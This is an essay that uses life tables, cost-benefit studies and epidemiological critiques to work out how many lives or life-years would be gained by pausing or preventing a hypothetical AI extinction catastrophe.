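# Delaying or preventing an AI catastrophe: counting the lives saved among people alive today

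## What it means to save a life when everyone dies eventually

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. They have proposed safety standards, limits on computing power, and pauses or bans on building more capable systems. People on both sides often count the results of such measures in lives. This is easy when a measure removes the danger for good, but much harder when it only delays the danger, as a pause may do, because most of the people who gain time will die of something else within a few decades.

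Suppose an AI system is going to kill everyone in 2030. Governments agree on a ten-year pause and keep to it, but they learn nothing useful, and in 2040 the same system kills everyone. Did the pause save eight billion lives, or none? Eight billion people who would have died in 2030 did not, but the catastrophe still killed everyone who had not died of something else by 2040.

Neither "none" nor "eight billion" is a good count of the lives saved by the pause. "None" ignores the ten years of life that nearly every person in the world gains, about 80 billion years in all, while "eight billion" treats the pause as equal to preventing the catastrophe altogether. Some people do gain as much from the pause as they would have from a permanent solution. About 730 million people are projected to die of ordinary causes from 2030 to 2039, according to UN figures listed by year on the population website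 Statistics Times (2025). With the pause, they die when they would have died in a world without dangerous AI.

Saving a life means postponing a death, because everyone dies eventually. A vaccine or a heart operation does this, and so would even a perfect AI treaty. The size of a rescue depends on how many people get extra time and how much they get.

### Measuring the extra time

The natural unit is the life-year, which is one year lived by one person. A doctor who revives an 80-year-old and a doctor who revives a five-year-old have each saved one life. But at 2026 death rates, which GeoRank republishes from the UN's life tables, the 80-year-old has on average 8.5 more years to live and the child has 71. Counting life-years instead of lives captures that difference.

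The hazard is the rate at which people who are still alive die, usually given per year. It is about 0.77% for the whole world in 2026, but it varies greatly with age. The UN life table implies a hazard of roughly 0.14% a year for people in their twenties and close to 10% for people in their eighties.

A survival curve shows the share of a starting population still alive at each later date. For newborns who face the 2026 death rates at every age, the curve falls slowly for six decades and then steeply. Of 1,000 such newborns, 939 reach 30, 831 reach 60, 490 reach 80 and 183 reach 90.

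Remaining life expectancy is the average number of years that people of a given age, or a whole population, have left to live. On a graph, it is the area under the survival curve. If the hazard stayed constant at *m* for life, the share of people alive after *t* years would be e^(−*mt*), and the area under that curve would be 1/*m*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses this formula for a world in which medicine has defeated ageing. People in that world keep the hazard of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for life, which gives them a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

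The shortcut is badly wrong for people as they are now. Dividing 1 by the world's present hazard of 0.77% a year gives 130 years, which is longer than anyone will live. The result is too high because the world's population is young, and most people's hazard will rise as they age.

The terms postponement and prevention apply to the catastrophe itself rather than to individual deaths. Postponement moves the catastrophe, or the date at which people run the risk of it, to a later time without changing its probability. Prevention lowers the probability that it ever happens. If the world faces a 20% risk in 2030, turning it into a 20% risk in 2040 is pure postponement, and turning it into a 15% risk in 2030 is pure prevention. A real pause could easily do both. The bleak case above is pure postponement of a certain catastrophe, which is why it shows the accounting problem so clearly. Deaths from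 everything except the AI catastrophe are called background mortality, and they continue in all these cases.

The total also depends on whose life-years are counted. The person-affecting view considers how things go for people who exist anyway, not whether more people come to exist. Bostrom contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which also counts future generations whose existence depends on present choices. On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction includes the lives of everyone who would have come later, possibly so many that today's eight billion barely affect the total. The person-affecting view leaves those people out. This makes the difference between postponing a catastrophe and preventing it smaller and harder to judge, since almost nobody alive today will live to 2130 anyway, barring a revolution in medicine.

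### How many people, and how long they have

The world has about 8.30 billion people in 2026, according to UN figures in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). Half are younger than 31.1. About 63.6 million people die each year, or 174,000 a day. Writing on AI risk often uses the round figure of 170,000 a day, which is a year or two old.

The UN projects that annual deaths will grow from 67.8 million in 2030 to 80.0 million in 2040 and 91.9 million in 2050, or about a quarter of a million a day in 2050. The total from 2026 to 2050 is about 1.9 billion. Deaths will increase even as life expectancy rises, because there will be more people and more of them will be old. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054.

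People alive in 2026 can expect, on average, more than 44.5 further years of life. Subtracting their average age (34.3) from life expectancy at birth (73.8) gives 39.5 years, which is too low.

The error comes from the people who die young. Life expectancy at birth is an average over all newborns, including the 2.6% who die in their first year and everyone else who dies in childhood or early adulthood. People now alive have already come through the dangers of every age behind them, so their average age at death will be higher than 73.8. The gap widens as people get older:

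| Age now | Expected age at death | Years left | 73.8 minus age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 76.4 | 71.4 | 68.8 |
| 30 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| 65 | 82.9 | 17.9 | 8.8 |
| 80 | 88.5 | 8.5 | −6.2 |

For someone aged 80, the subtraction gives a negative number of remaining years. This matters because the method does the same for everyone aged 75 or older, about 340 million people.

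The right method is to average the remaining life expectancy at each age, weighted by the number of people of that age. *The coming acceleration of global population ageing* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2008) used this average as a measure of how old a population is, and put it at 43.8 years for the world in 2000. Life expectancy at birth was then 66.4 and the mean age was 29.7, so subtraction would have given 36.7, about seven years too low. The weighted average for the population and life table of 2026 is about 45 years per person, or roughly 370 billion life-years for 8.3 billion people. A catastrophe tomorrow would destroy that many if death rates otherwise stayed as they are.

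The life table uses the death rates of a single year, which will probably change. If they keep falling, as the UN expects, people now alive have somewhat more than 45 years left on average. Bostrom uses a lower figure of 40 years, which he gets by subtracting a median age of about 30 from a life expectancy at birth of 73 and rounding down. The five-year difference hardly matters next to 1,400 years, but it matters more when only ordinary lifespans are at stake.

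### A cause of death that takes all ages at once

Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms the best human minds at almost every kind of intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that roughly matches people at such work. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely because, he says, his argument does not depend on where the line falls. Counting the lives saved does not depend on it either, but it does require a description of the disaster. An extinction-level AI catastrophe is one in which AI systems that people can no longer control kill everyone, or so nearly everyone that humanity does not recover. In Bostrom's simplest model, the catastrophe is "immediate universal death" at launch. Any real disaster would be more complicated, but this simplification gives the catastrophe a date and leaves no survivors to account for.

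Unlike nearly every other cause of death, a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill people of each age in proportion to their share of the population. Ordinary deaths are mostly among the old, and increasingly so. The UN Population Division expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or above, up from 17% in 1995. Deaths of children under five fell below 5 million in 2023, out of some 62 million deaths at all ages. In such a catastrophe, two billion of the dead would be children under 15, who make up 24% of the population but have about 37% of its remaining life-years, based on the 2026 life table. People aged 65 and over make up 11% of the population and have about 3% of its remaining life-years.

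Counting deaths therefore understates how bad the catastrophe would be compared with familiar causes of death. Eight billion deaths is about 130 years' worth at the present rate, but the average victim would also lose 45 years of life, while a person who dies at 80 loses 8.5 on average.

Because everyone dies eventually, postponing a catastrophe comes close to preventing it for an old person but falls far short for a child. A 75-year-old has about 11 years left on average and would live about eight of them during a ten-year pause. A five-year-old would live through practically all ten years of the pause but would still lose about six decades if the catastrophe came at the end of it.

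Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a global ban on advanced AI, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom builds his case on the reply that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He is plainly right that everyone alive today would eventually die. Whether this counts against a delay depends on whether superintelligence, if it went well, would keep people alive much longer, and on how many people alive today would live long enough to benefit.

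### Four ways to keep the account

For people now alive, there are four main ways to work out what a delay is worth:

1. Multiply the cut in the risk of catastrophe by the number of people alive, so that one percentage point off the risk counts as 83 million lives.
2. Credit the delay with the life-years that people live while it lasts, and with nothing after the catastrophe arrives.
3. Charge the delay with the people who die during it and whom a safe superintelligence might have kept alive.
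4. Credit the delay with whatever it takes off the probability of catastrophe, because researchers and governments used the time to make the eventual launch safer.

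## Multiplying the cut in risk by the number of people alive

The first account needs only two numbers, the fall in the probability of catastrophe and the size of the population:

lives saved = (risk without the measure − risk with it) × people alive

A treaty that lowered the risk from 20% to 15% would save an expected 415 million people, which is 5% of 8.30 billion. This figure is an average over the ways things might go. The treaty saves everyone in 5% of them and makes no difference in the other 95%, where the catastrophe either happens anyway or was never going to happen.

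Anyone can check this multiplication or redo it with a different guess about the risk. Because the result is a number of lives, readers can compare it with how many lives a malaria charity or a road-safety rule saves for the same money. Readers also don't need an opinion about future generations, since 415 million is a lot of people even on the person-affecting view.

A probability always refers to some period, and the number of lives saved depends on which period is used. Suppose a pause only delays a 20% risk from 2030 to 2040. Over the 2030s, it cuts the risk from 20% to zero and saves 1.66 billion lives, but over the century it leaves the risk unchanged and saves nobody. Both results follow from applying the formula correctly. To interpret a published estimate, readers therefore need to know over what period the risk falls and what happens to the survivors afterwards.

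### A billion dollars for one year of lower risk

The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis made this calculation for 2018 in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He multiplied 7.6 billion people by 32.5 remaining years each to get 247 billion life-years. He assumed that the risk of extinction from all causes was 1% over the century, spread evenly, or 0.01% a year. He also assumed that a project costing $1 billion a year would lower the annual risk by a hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%. He took this last assumption from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had studied biological risks rather than AI.

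With those values, $1 billion saves an expected 7,600 lives at about $130,000 each, or 247,000 life-years at about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges instead of single values, and got about 330,000 life-years and a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is about three times as high as $1 billion divided by 330,000, probably because some combinations of inputs make safety very expensive and pull the average up. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk was a worse buy than the best global health programmes but a better one than much of the extra health spending in rich countries.

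Lewis's estimate assumes that the risk falls for a single year and that everyone who survives that year lives all 32.5 remaining years. Some of them would die in a later catastrophe, but at a risk of one in 10,000 a year, that is only about 0.3% of them, so ignoring these deaths has almost no effect on the result. It would matter at the much higher risks that many people now attach to AI.

The estimate of 32.5 remaining years per person is a bigger source of error. Lewis subtracted a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, a shortcut that underestimates the years people have left. Using the weighted average of about 45 years would lower his cost per life-year by more than a quarter.

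### Comparisons with charity

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to give money where it does the most good, were making rougher calculations of this kind in 2022. The one for AI started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk of existential catastrophe this century and assumed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would lower the risk to 9.9%. That would save 8 million of 8 billion people for $3 billion, or $375 each. Similar calculations gave $1,000 per life for work against engineered pandemics and $1,250 for work against nuclear war. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a life through global health programmes, such as handing out bed nets, cost about $4,500.

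On these numbers AI safety looks 12 times as cost-effective as bed nets, but the inputs are uncertain by more than a factor of 12. The "1%" behind the AI figure could have meant a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point, and the second reading gives $37.50 per life. The pandemic figure began as a published estimate of about $104,000 per life, which was then divided by 100 because it was considered conservative. GiveWell's figure, by contrast, is based on years of work on programmes whose effects researchers can measure.

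The AI calculation also multiplies a risk spread over a century by the number of people alive now, as if they would all still be alive when the catastrophe came. The average person has about 45 years left, so if the catastrophe is equally likely to come in any of the next 100 years, on average only about 45% of today's people would still be alive when it came. Counting only those people raises the cost from $375 to about $830 per life. They would also be older by then and have fewer years to lose.

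### What a government would pay

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies the test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. The test uses the value per statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the VSL is $10 million.

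Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
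2. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The government pays at the start and the benefit comes at the end of the decade. A discount rate of 7% a year, by which later benefits count for less than earlier ones, reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the American life-years saved in 2035 would go to people who were already alive in 2025. Counting only those people leaves $517 billion in benefits, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think the package would actually cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

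They also give a version in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which weight each year by the health of the person living it. At $100,000 per QALY the benefit is $412 billion, so the package only just passes the cost-benefit test. They do not restrict this version to people already alive. Doing so lowers the benefit to about $330 billion, and the package fails. It passes easily if the cut in risk is 0.5 points instead of 0.1. The case for the package is therefore quite strong, but it depends more on how much the measures reduce the risk than one would think from the $646 billion estimate.

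This calculation counts a reduction in risk over one decade and values each survivor's life as a full ordinary life. Shulman and Thornley start from a risk of 1.85% per decade, so accounting for later catastrophes would lower the total by only a few percent. The package has little to do with slowing AI. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest pays for defences against pandemics. They mention slowing dangerous technologies by paying researchers to do something else, but list this among measures that would impose extreme costs on people alive today.

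The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, deals with AI alone. In his model the world faces a one-off risk, which it runs only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending during the period lowers the risk. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. With a 1% risk and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so spending a little under 2% of GDP would be worthwhile.

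Jones's more detailed model assumes, in its baseline, that money can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

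Unlike the 2022 sums, Jones's model allows for people getting older while they wait. He treats the average American as a 40-year-old with 40 years to live. By the time the risk arrives ten years later, that person has only 30 years to lose, so Jones scales the value of the life down from $10 million to $7.5 million. After that date, though, AI never threatens anyone again. (An earlier model of his asked how much risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.)

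In Jones's model, money buys prevention. Applying his $7.5 million or the agencies' full VSL to a catastrophe that is only postponed would overstate the benefit. By his proportional rule, ten extra years for that 40-year-old would be worth about $2.5 million.

### Why epidemiologists distrust counts of lives saved

*Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues, 2020) shows that nobody can use mortality data, even from a randomised trial, to work out how many people air pollution killed early. Researchers can, however, estimate the total number of life-years lost. Reports on air pollution often give a number of "premature deaths", which readers naturally take for the number of people killed early.

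A small example shows why. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, imagined pairs of perfectly matched twins, one of whom breathes something harmful while the other does not. Suppose there are two pairs. The exposed twins, Ann and Bob, die at 60 and 70. The unexposed twins die at 70 and 80, but the researcher does not know which of them is Ann's twin and which is Bob's. If the exposure never lengthens a life, two histories fit the data:

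| | Age at death | Without exposure, first history | Without exposure, second history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Bob | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Life-years lost | | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths brought forward | | 2 | 1 |

The exposure may have killed Ann and Bob ten years early each, or it may have killed Ann 20 years early and done nothing to Bob. Either way, it took 20 years of life in total. More data of the same kind would not show which happened, because a researcher sees each person die only once and cannot compare them with an identical person who was not exposed.

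In large populations, the number of deaths that an exposure brings forward can be very uncertain. The usual method compares death rates at high and low exposure. If the first is *R* times the second, the method attributes a fraction (*R* − 1)/*R* of the deaths to the exposure. With an *R* of 1.25, that is 20%. Hammitt and colleagues found that, if the exposure is harmful, it could bring forward as few as 0.37 times the attributed fraction of deaths, or all of them. In this example, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 100%.

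A raised death rate produces no extra deaths if people are followed for long enough. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, consider a study that continues until everyone in it has died. The exposed and unexposed groups then have the same number of deaths, one per person. A researcher who calculated the exposed group's deaths from its raised death rate would count more deaths than there were people in the group. The count for the ten-year pause has the same problem.

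Some researchers who produce pollution figures largely accept the criticism. In *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants*, Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) defend the usual death count as reasonable but concede that it is ambiguous, and they prefer to count years of life lost. They add that pollution probably harms many more people than the death count suggests, with each losing less life.

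The objection weakens the economic estimates less than one might expect. A VSL is a price for a small change in risk, so it can be used without knowing who would have died or how many deaths came early. Hammitt and colleagues themselves say that the average change in the hazard is enough to value a policy when nobody can tell who faces the larger and smaller changes in risk. The figures from Shulman and Thornley and from Jones could therefore be valid even if nobody could count the lives saved, but they would still have to be based on a price for the right number of extra years.

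### When another cause of death takes over

The number of years gained by saving people's lives depends on how soon they die of something else. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated this for cancer in the United States in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (1977). Cancer caused about 18% of deaths there, and a cure would have prevented 350,000 cancer deaths in the first year. But at 1964 death rates, it would have raised a newborn boy's life expectancy by only 2.265 years, or about 3%.

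Both figures are right. Keyfitz calculated that if doctors saved 30,000 cancer patients in one month, only about 24 of them would die of something else that month. But over the following years, many would reach the ages at which heart disease was common. If 18% of people are cured and the average gain across the whole population is 2.265 years, each person cured gains only about a dozen years.

Keyfitz summarised the general effect in a number called *H*, the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1% at every age. If *l*(*a*) is the share of people still alive at age *a*, then

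*H* = −∫ *l*(*a*) ln *l*(*a*) d*a* / ∫ *l*(*a*) d*a*

If the risk of death were the same at every age, *H* would be 1, and cutting that risk by 1% would raise life expectancy by 1%. If everyone died on their 75th birthday, *H* would be 0. For American men in 1964 it was about 0.2, because most died within a fairly narrow range of old ages, and those who escaped one disease would soon have faced another. The part of *H* due to cancer was 0.03.

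Much of this does not carry over to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone on one date. The problem of Ann and Bob almost disappears. Brunekreef, Miller and Hurley (2007), in *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved*, accept that investigators may be able to identify the deaths due to an immediate external cause, such as an accident, and a universal catastrophe would be such a cause. Of the 8.3 billion dead, only about 174,000 would have died that day anyway. Everyone else would clearly have died early. The number of people at risk is known better than anything else in the calculation, but mortality data cannot supply the probability of the catastrophe, which is the most uncertain quantity.

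Other causes of death also reduce the benefit of preventing extinction less than the benefit of preventing cancer deaths, because cancer patients are mostly old and people saved from extinction would be of all ages. If a measure removes the danger for good, multiplying the cut in risk by the population gives a fair estimate of how many people benefit, and multiplying that number by 45 gives a fair estimate of the life-years they gain.

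The comparison with cancer is much closer when the danger remains. If a catastrophe is certain to happen and is only delayed from 2030 to 2040, most of the people saved in 2030 die in it in 2040. The people saved gain a little under ten years on average, even less than Keyfitz's cancer patients.

Keyfitz also warned that his 2.265 years was an upper limit. He had assumed that people cured of cancer would be as healthy as anyone else their age, but they were probably more prone to other diseases. A world that has just avoided an AI catastrophe may likewise be in more danger than average, since the same companies may still be racing and the same technical problems may still be unsolved. It could be in less danger if the escape frightened governments into acting or gave researchers time to find a solution. If the survivors faced a further 10% risk every year, they would live about nine more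 years on average instead of 45, but the count of lives saved in 2030 would be the same.

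## Crediting a delay with the years it adds

The second account counts the years people live, so a rescue followed by an early death counts for less than one followed by a long life. On this account, a delay has value even if the catastrophe comes at the end. That value depends on how many people are alive during the delay and how much of it they live through.

The account follows from the point that saving a life only postpones a death. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the same point in *Lives Can't be Saved* (2012), and adds that not all extensions of life are equal and that talk of saving lives hides this.

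This account leaves out any good that advanced AI might do, so delaying it has no downside, just as delaying an asteroid strike would have none. It also counts every year of life equally, whereas health economists often discount later years.

### How a delay compares with prevention

Suppose *N* people are alive now, and a catastrophe is certain to kill everyone *T* years from now. Let *S*(*t*) be the share of today's people who would still be alive after *t* years if background mortality were the only cause of death. Moving the catastrophe back by *D* years gives them whatever life they live between the old date and the new one:

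life-years gained = *N* × ∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = *T* to *t* = *T* + *D*

The integral is the area under the survival curve between the two dates. Preventing the catastrophe would give today's people all the years represented by the area after *T*.

With a constant hazard *m*, *S*(*t*) is e^(−*mt*), and both areas have simple formulas:

gain from delay = *N* × e^(−*mT*) × (1 − e^(−*mD*)) / *m*

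gain from prevention = *N* × e^(−*mT*) / *m*

Dividing the first by the second gives the share of prevention's value that a delay captures:

share captured = 1 − e^(−*mD*)

With a constant hazard, the share that a delay captures does not depend on the original date *T*, so a ten-year delay captures the same share whether the catastrophe was due tomorrow or in 30 years.

Using the world's present death rate of 0.77% a year greatly overstates how long people have left, so it makes a ten-year delay seem to have only 7% of the value of prevention. A rate of 2.5% is more useful because it gives Bostrom's round figure of 40 remaining years.

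An actual life table makes the stand-in unnecessary. The table below combines GeoRank's 2026 survival rates with the age groups in Marko Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. It covers only people alive in 2026 and assumes that the catastrophe would otherwise happen immediately and that death rates stay as they are.

| Length of delay | Share captured, constant hazard of 2.5% | Share captured, 2026 life table | Life-years gained | People who die of other causes first |
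|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12% | 11% | 41 billion | 0.32 billion |
| 10 years | 22% | 21% | 80 billion | 0.68 billion |
| 20 years | 39% | 41% | 152 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 50 years | 71% | 83% | 309 billion | 4.7 billion |

The simple formula works well for delays of up to 20 years, but partly by luck. Under it, 22% of people die of ordinary causes in the first decade, compared with 8% in the life table. It also leaves 8% of today's people alive after a century, when almost none would be. Because of these extra survivors, the formula overstates how much life people would still have to lose after a 50-year delay, and so underrates the delay.

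On the life table, a delay of about 25 years has half the value of prevention, and a delay of a century has practically all of it. So for people alive today, prevention is the same as a long enough delay. Two consecutive five-year delays are worth exactly as much as one ten-year delay. The first five-year delay adds about 41 billion life-years, and the second adds about 39 billion.

The catastrophe's original date does matter once people age realistically. A ten-year delay gives people alive today 80 billion life-years if the catastrophe was due now, 72 billion if it was due in ten years and 63 billion if it was due in 20, because fewer of them would still be alive to benefit. But the value of prevention falls faster, because those still alive would also be older and have fewer years left. The share of prevention's value that the delay captures therefore rises from 21% to 25% and then 29%.

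If the catastrophe is only a possibility, the expected gain from a delay is the life-years it would add multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe. Postponing an immediate 20% risk by ten years gives people now alive an expected 16 billion life-years. Lowering the risk from 20% to about 15.7%, with no delay, would give them the same number. A ten-year pause during which nobody learns anything is therefore worth as much to them as a fairly large permanent cut in the risk.

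However, a ten-year delay gives nearly everyone nearly ten years, while prevention gives the most years to the young. Children under 15 get about 25% of the life-years from the delay but would get 37% of those from prevention. People aged 65 and over get about 9% of the life-years from the delay and would get about 3% of those from prevention. The delay gives a child under five 13% of the years that prevention would, and gives someone in their early eighties 85%.

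### Four counts of the lives saved by one delay

Most people who hear about a rescue want to know how many lives it saved. For a ten-year delay of a certain and otherwise immediate catastrophe, there are at least four answers:

| Lives saved | What the number measures |
|---|---|
| None | The change in the probability that the catastrophe ever happens, multiplied by the population |
| 0.68 billion | People now alive who die of something else before the catastrophe arrives |
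| 1.8 billion | Life-years gained, divided by the average of 45 years that people have left |
| 8.3 billion | People whom the catastrophe would have killed at the original date and who survive that date |

If a delay only moves the catastrophe to a later date, it saves no lives in the sense of averting the catastrophe. The first account also gives a count of zero if its period is long enough to include the new date. But zero is plainly wrong as a measure of what people gained, because it gives a ten-year delay the same score as no delay at all.

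The figure of 0.68 billion may seem like a careful count of the lives saved by the delay, because it includes only people who escape the catastrophe, for whom the delay was as good as prevention. By this count, the delay only gave the other 7.6 billion some extra time.

The people who die during the delay gain the least from it. They live through about five years of it on average, while the survivors live through all ten. Those who die receive about 3.5 billion of the 80 billion life-years the delay adds, or 4%, so a count that includes only them leaves out 96% of the benefit.

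The count also wrongly rises when more people die of other causes during the pause. If a pandemic doubled the number of ordinary deaths, twice as many people would die before the AI catastrophe could kill them, and the pause would appear to have saved about 1.4 billion lives. If better medicine halved the number of deaths, the pause would appear to have saved only 0.34 billion, even though people would have lived longer.

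The confusion may come partly from the constant-hazard formula, in which 1 − e^(−*mD*) is both the share of people who die during the delay and the share of prevention's life-years that the delay provides. Someone using that formula could count deaths during the delay and get the right total, even though the method is wrong. With real ages, 8% of people die during the delay, while the delay provides 21% of prevention's life-years.

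The delay adds 80 billion life-years, as much as permanently saving 1.8 billion people of average age. Dividing the life-years by Bostrom's 40 instead of 45 gives 2.0 billion lives. Other divisors can change the result much more. Dividing by the 71 years that a five-year-old has left gives 1.1 billion lives, and dividing by the 8.5 years that an 80-year-old has left gives 9.4 billion, more than the world's population. Reporting the life-years, or the average gain of 9.6 years per person, avoids having to choose a divisor. In *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved*, Brunekreef, Miller and Hurley likewise recommend estimating the average loss of life expectancy instead of a number of deaths.

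The largest figure, 8.3 billion, is true on the day after the catastrophe would have happened. It also has a philosophical defence. The philosopher John Harris, who opposed using QALYs to ration medical care, wrote in 1987 that "Each life counts for one and that is why more count for more". He concluded that doctors should try to save as many lives as they can, rather than as many life-years. By that rule, a ten-year delay is as good as permanent prevention, since each saves everyone.

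Chappell replies in *Against “Saving Lives”* that this makes no sense if, as Harris himself admits, saving a life only ever means postponing a death. People can matter equally without every extension of life being equally valuable, and one extra year for one person is worth less than 20 extra years for another.

Applying Harris's rule to an AI catastrophe makes the difficulty worse. A one-day delay would also count as saving 8.3 billion lives. If governments postponed the catastrophe by a year, ten times in a row, each postponement would count as saving nearly everyone again, for a total of about 80 billion lives in a population of 8.3 billion. Counting only the last rescue of each person would avoid this repetition, but then nobody could say how many lives a pause had saved until it was clear whether another would follow.

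Counting life-years also has the drawback of treating two very different outcomes as roughly equal. In one, all 8.3 billion people get ten more years, so everyone loses their later decades and no child reaches old age. In the other, 1.8 billion people live out a full remaining lifetime and the rest die immediately. Anyone who thinks a complete life is worth more than the sum of its years will say that this method gives delay too much credit, while someone who gives priority to getting everybody a little more time will say that it gives too little.

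### The price of one day

One attempt to put a price on delay, by an anonymous writer in the effective altruism movement, concerned a single day. It concluded that delaying AGI by one day is worth about as much as giving half a billion dollars to the charities that GiveWell recommends. The steps are:

1. An extra $300 million for those charities would save about 30,000 lives, or one for every $10,000.
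2. If each of those people lives another 50 years, a day of life costs about 55 cents, which the estimate rounds to 50.
3. AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the world has about 10 billion people.
4. Delaying AGI by a day therefore adds an expected 10% × 10 billion, or 1 billion, days of life.
5. At 50 cents each, those days are worth $500 million.

The 10% chance of extinction in this estimate is a one-off risk attached to AGI, and a day's delay moves the whole risk back by a day without changing its size. One reader mistakenly objected that the estimate required a 10% chance every day. The estimate is a small case of pure postponement, and it is proportional to the risk, so at 1% a day's delay would be worth $50 million.

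The population figure is too high by about a fifth, and using 8.3 billion people lowers the result to about $415 million. The charity prices are also out of date. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives. That is just under $5,000 per life, and the actual cost is lower because some of the money went to programmes with other aims. If saving a life costs $5,000 and adds 50 years, a day of delay would be worth about $225 million.

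So the estimated value of the delay fell by almost half because saving lives through charity was cheaper than the writer had assumed, even though people would have gained exactly as much time from the delay. A comparison in life-years is steadier because it leaves out prices. Delaying a 10% risk by one day adds about 2.3 million life-years. GiveWell expects a year of its grants to save 86,000 lives, which at 50 years each come to 4.3 million life-years. On this account, two days of delay would do roughly as much good as those grants do by preventing early deaths.

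Another reader made a better objection, which was that no projects were ready to turn $500 million into a one-day postponement of dangerous AI. Some projects might achieve one for much less, but they could not absorb large sums as a bed-net programme can, and many would need years to set up. A donor with $500 million therefore can't choose between the two options that the estimate compares. The reader concluded that people who take the risk seriously should work on creating such projects. Where suitable projects existed, donors who care only about doing the most good could probably do more in AI safety than in global health.

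The same reader pointed out that 50 cents is the price of a day of life, not its worth. The price is low because some very cheap ways of saving lives still lack funding. If donors could buy many days of delay at $500 million each, charitable money would run out and the price they had to accept for a day of life would rise. At that rate, a full year of delay would cost over $180 billion, hundreds of times what GiveWell directs in a year.

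People in rich countries pay far more than 50 cents to live another day. At the $100,000 per QALY that Shulman and Thornley used, a day in full health is worth $274. Delaying a 10% risk by one day would then be worth about $9.6 billion to the 349 million people in the United States alone, about 20 times the original estimate for the whole world. Both calculations use the same risk and formula, but the original values a day of life at what it costs to buy one elsewhere, rather than at what people would pay for it.

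A third objection, more of a puzzle, is that a delay seems to achieve nothing, or even to make matters worse if the population grows. If the population stayed at 10 billion forever, with an average of 50 years left per person, extinction would destroy 500 billion life-years whether it happened today or a century from now. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion some 60 years from now, so a catastrophe then would kill more people than one today.

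The puzzle comes from counting only the life-years that the catastrophe destroys when it arrives and leaving out those that people live before then. In the imaginary world, people live a trillion life-years during the century of delay. The puzzle also comes from switching from one group of people to another. At 2026 death rates, about 2.5 billion of the people alive today would still be alive in 2086, with about 32 billion life-years left between them, compared with the 372 billion that today's people have left now. For today's people, a catastrophe in 2086 would be less than a tenth as bad as one in 2026, even though it would kill more people in total.

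### Whether five more years is half as much life again

The most direct argument for delay for its own sake comes from a comment on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), an essay about people who want AI to advance quickly. The commenter asked whether a pause would be worthwhile even if it only postponed the risk by five years. They argued that if AI would otherwise kill everyone in ten years, a five-year pause would create 50% more future value, since people would have 15 years instead of ten.

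The 50% is slightly too high for people now alive, because some of them will die of other causes. The life table gives them 80 billion life-years in the first ten years and 37 billion in the next five, so the pause adds 47%, raising the average from 9.6 years per person to 14.1. Few young people die of other causes, so children under five gain almost the full 50%. People in their early eighties gain only about 13%, because most of them would die before the extra years began.

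A bigger problem is that a 50% increase in a short remaining life adds few years. The pause adds 4.5 years per person, about 13% of the 35 that preventing the catastrophe would add. The 50% is relative to the ten years left before the catastrophe, so the same pause would look even better if the catastrophe were closer. With only one year left, five more years would be an increase of nearly 500%, but the number of years added per person would hardly change.

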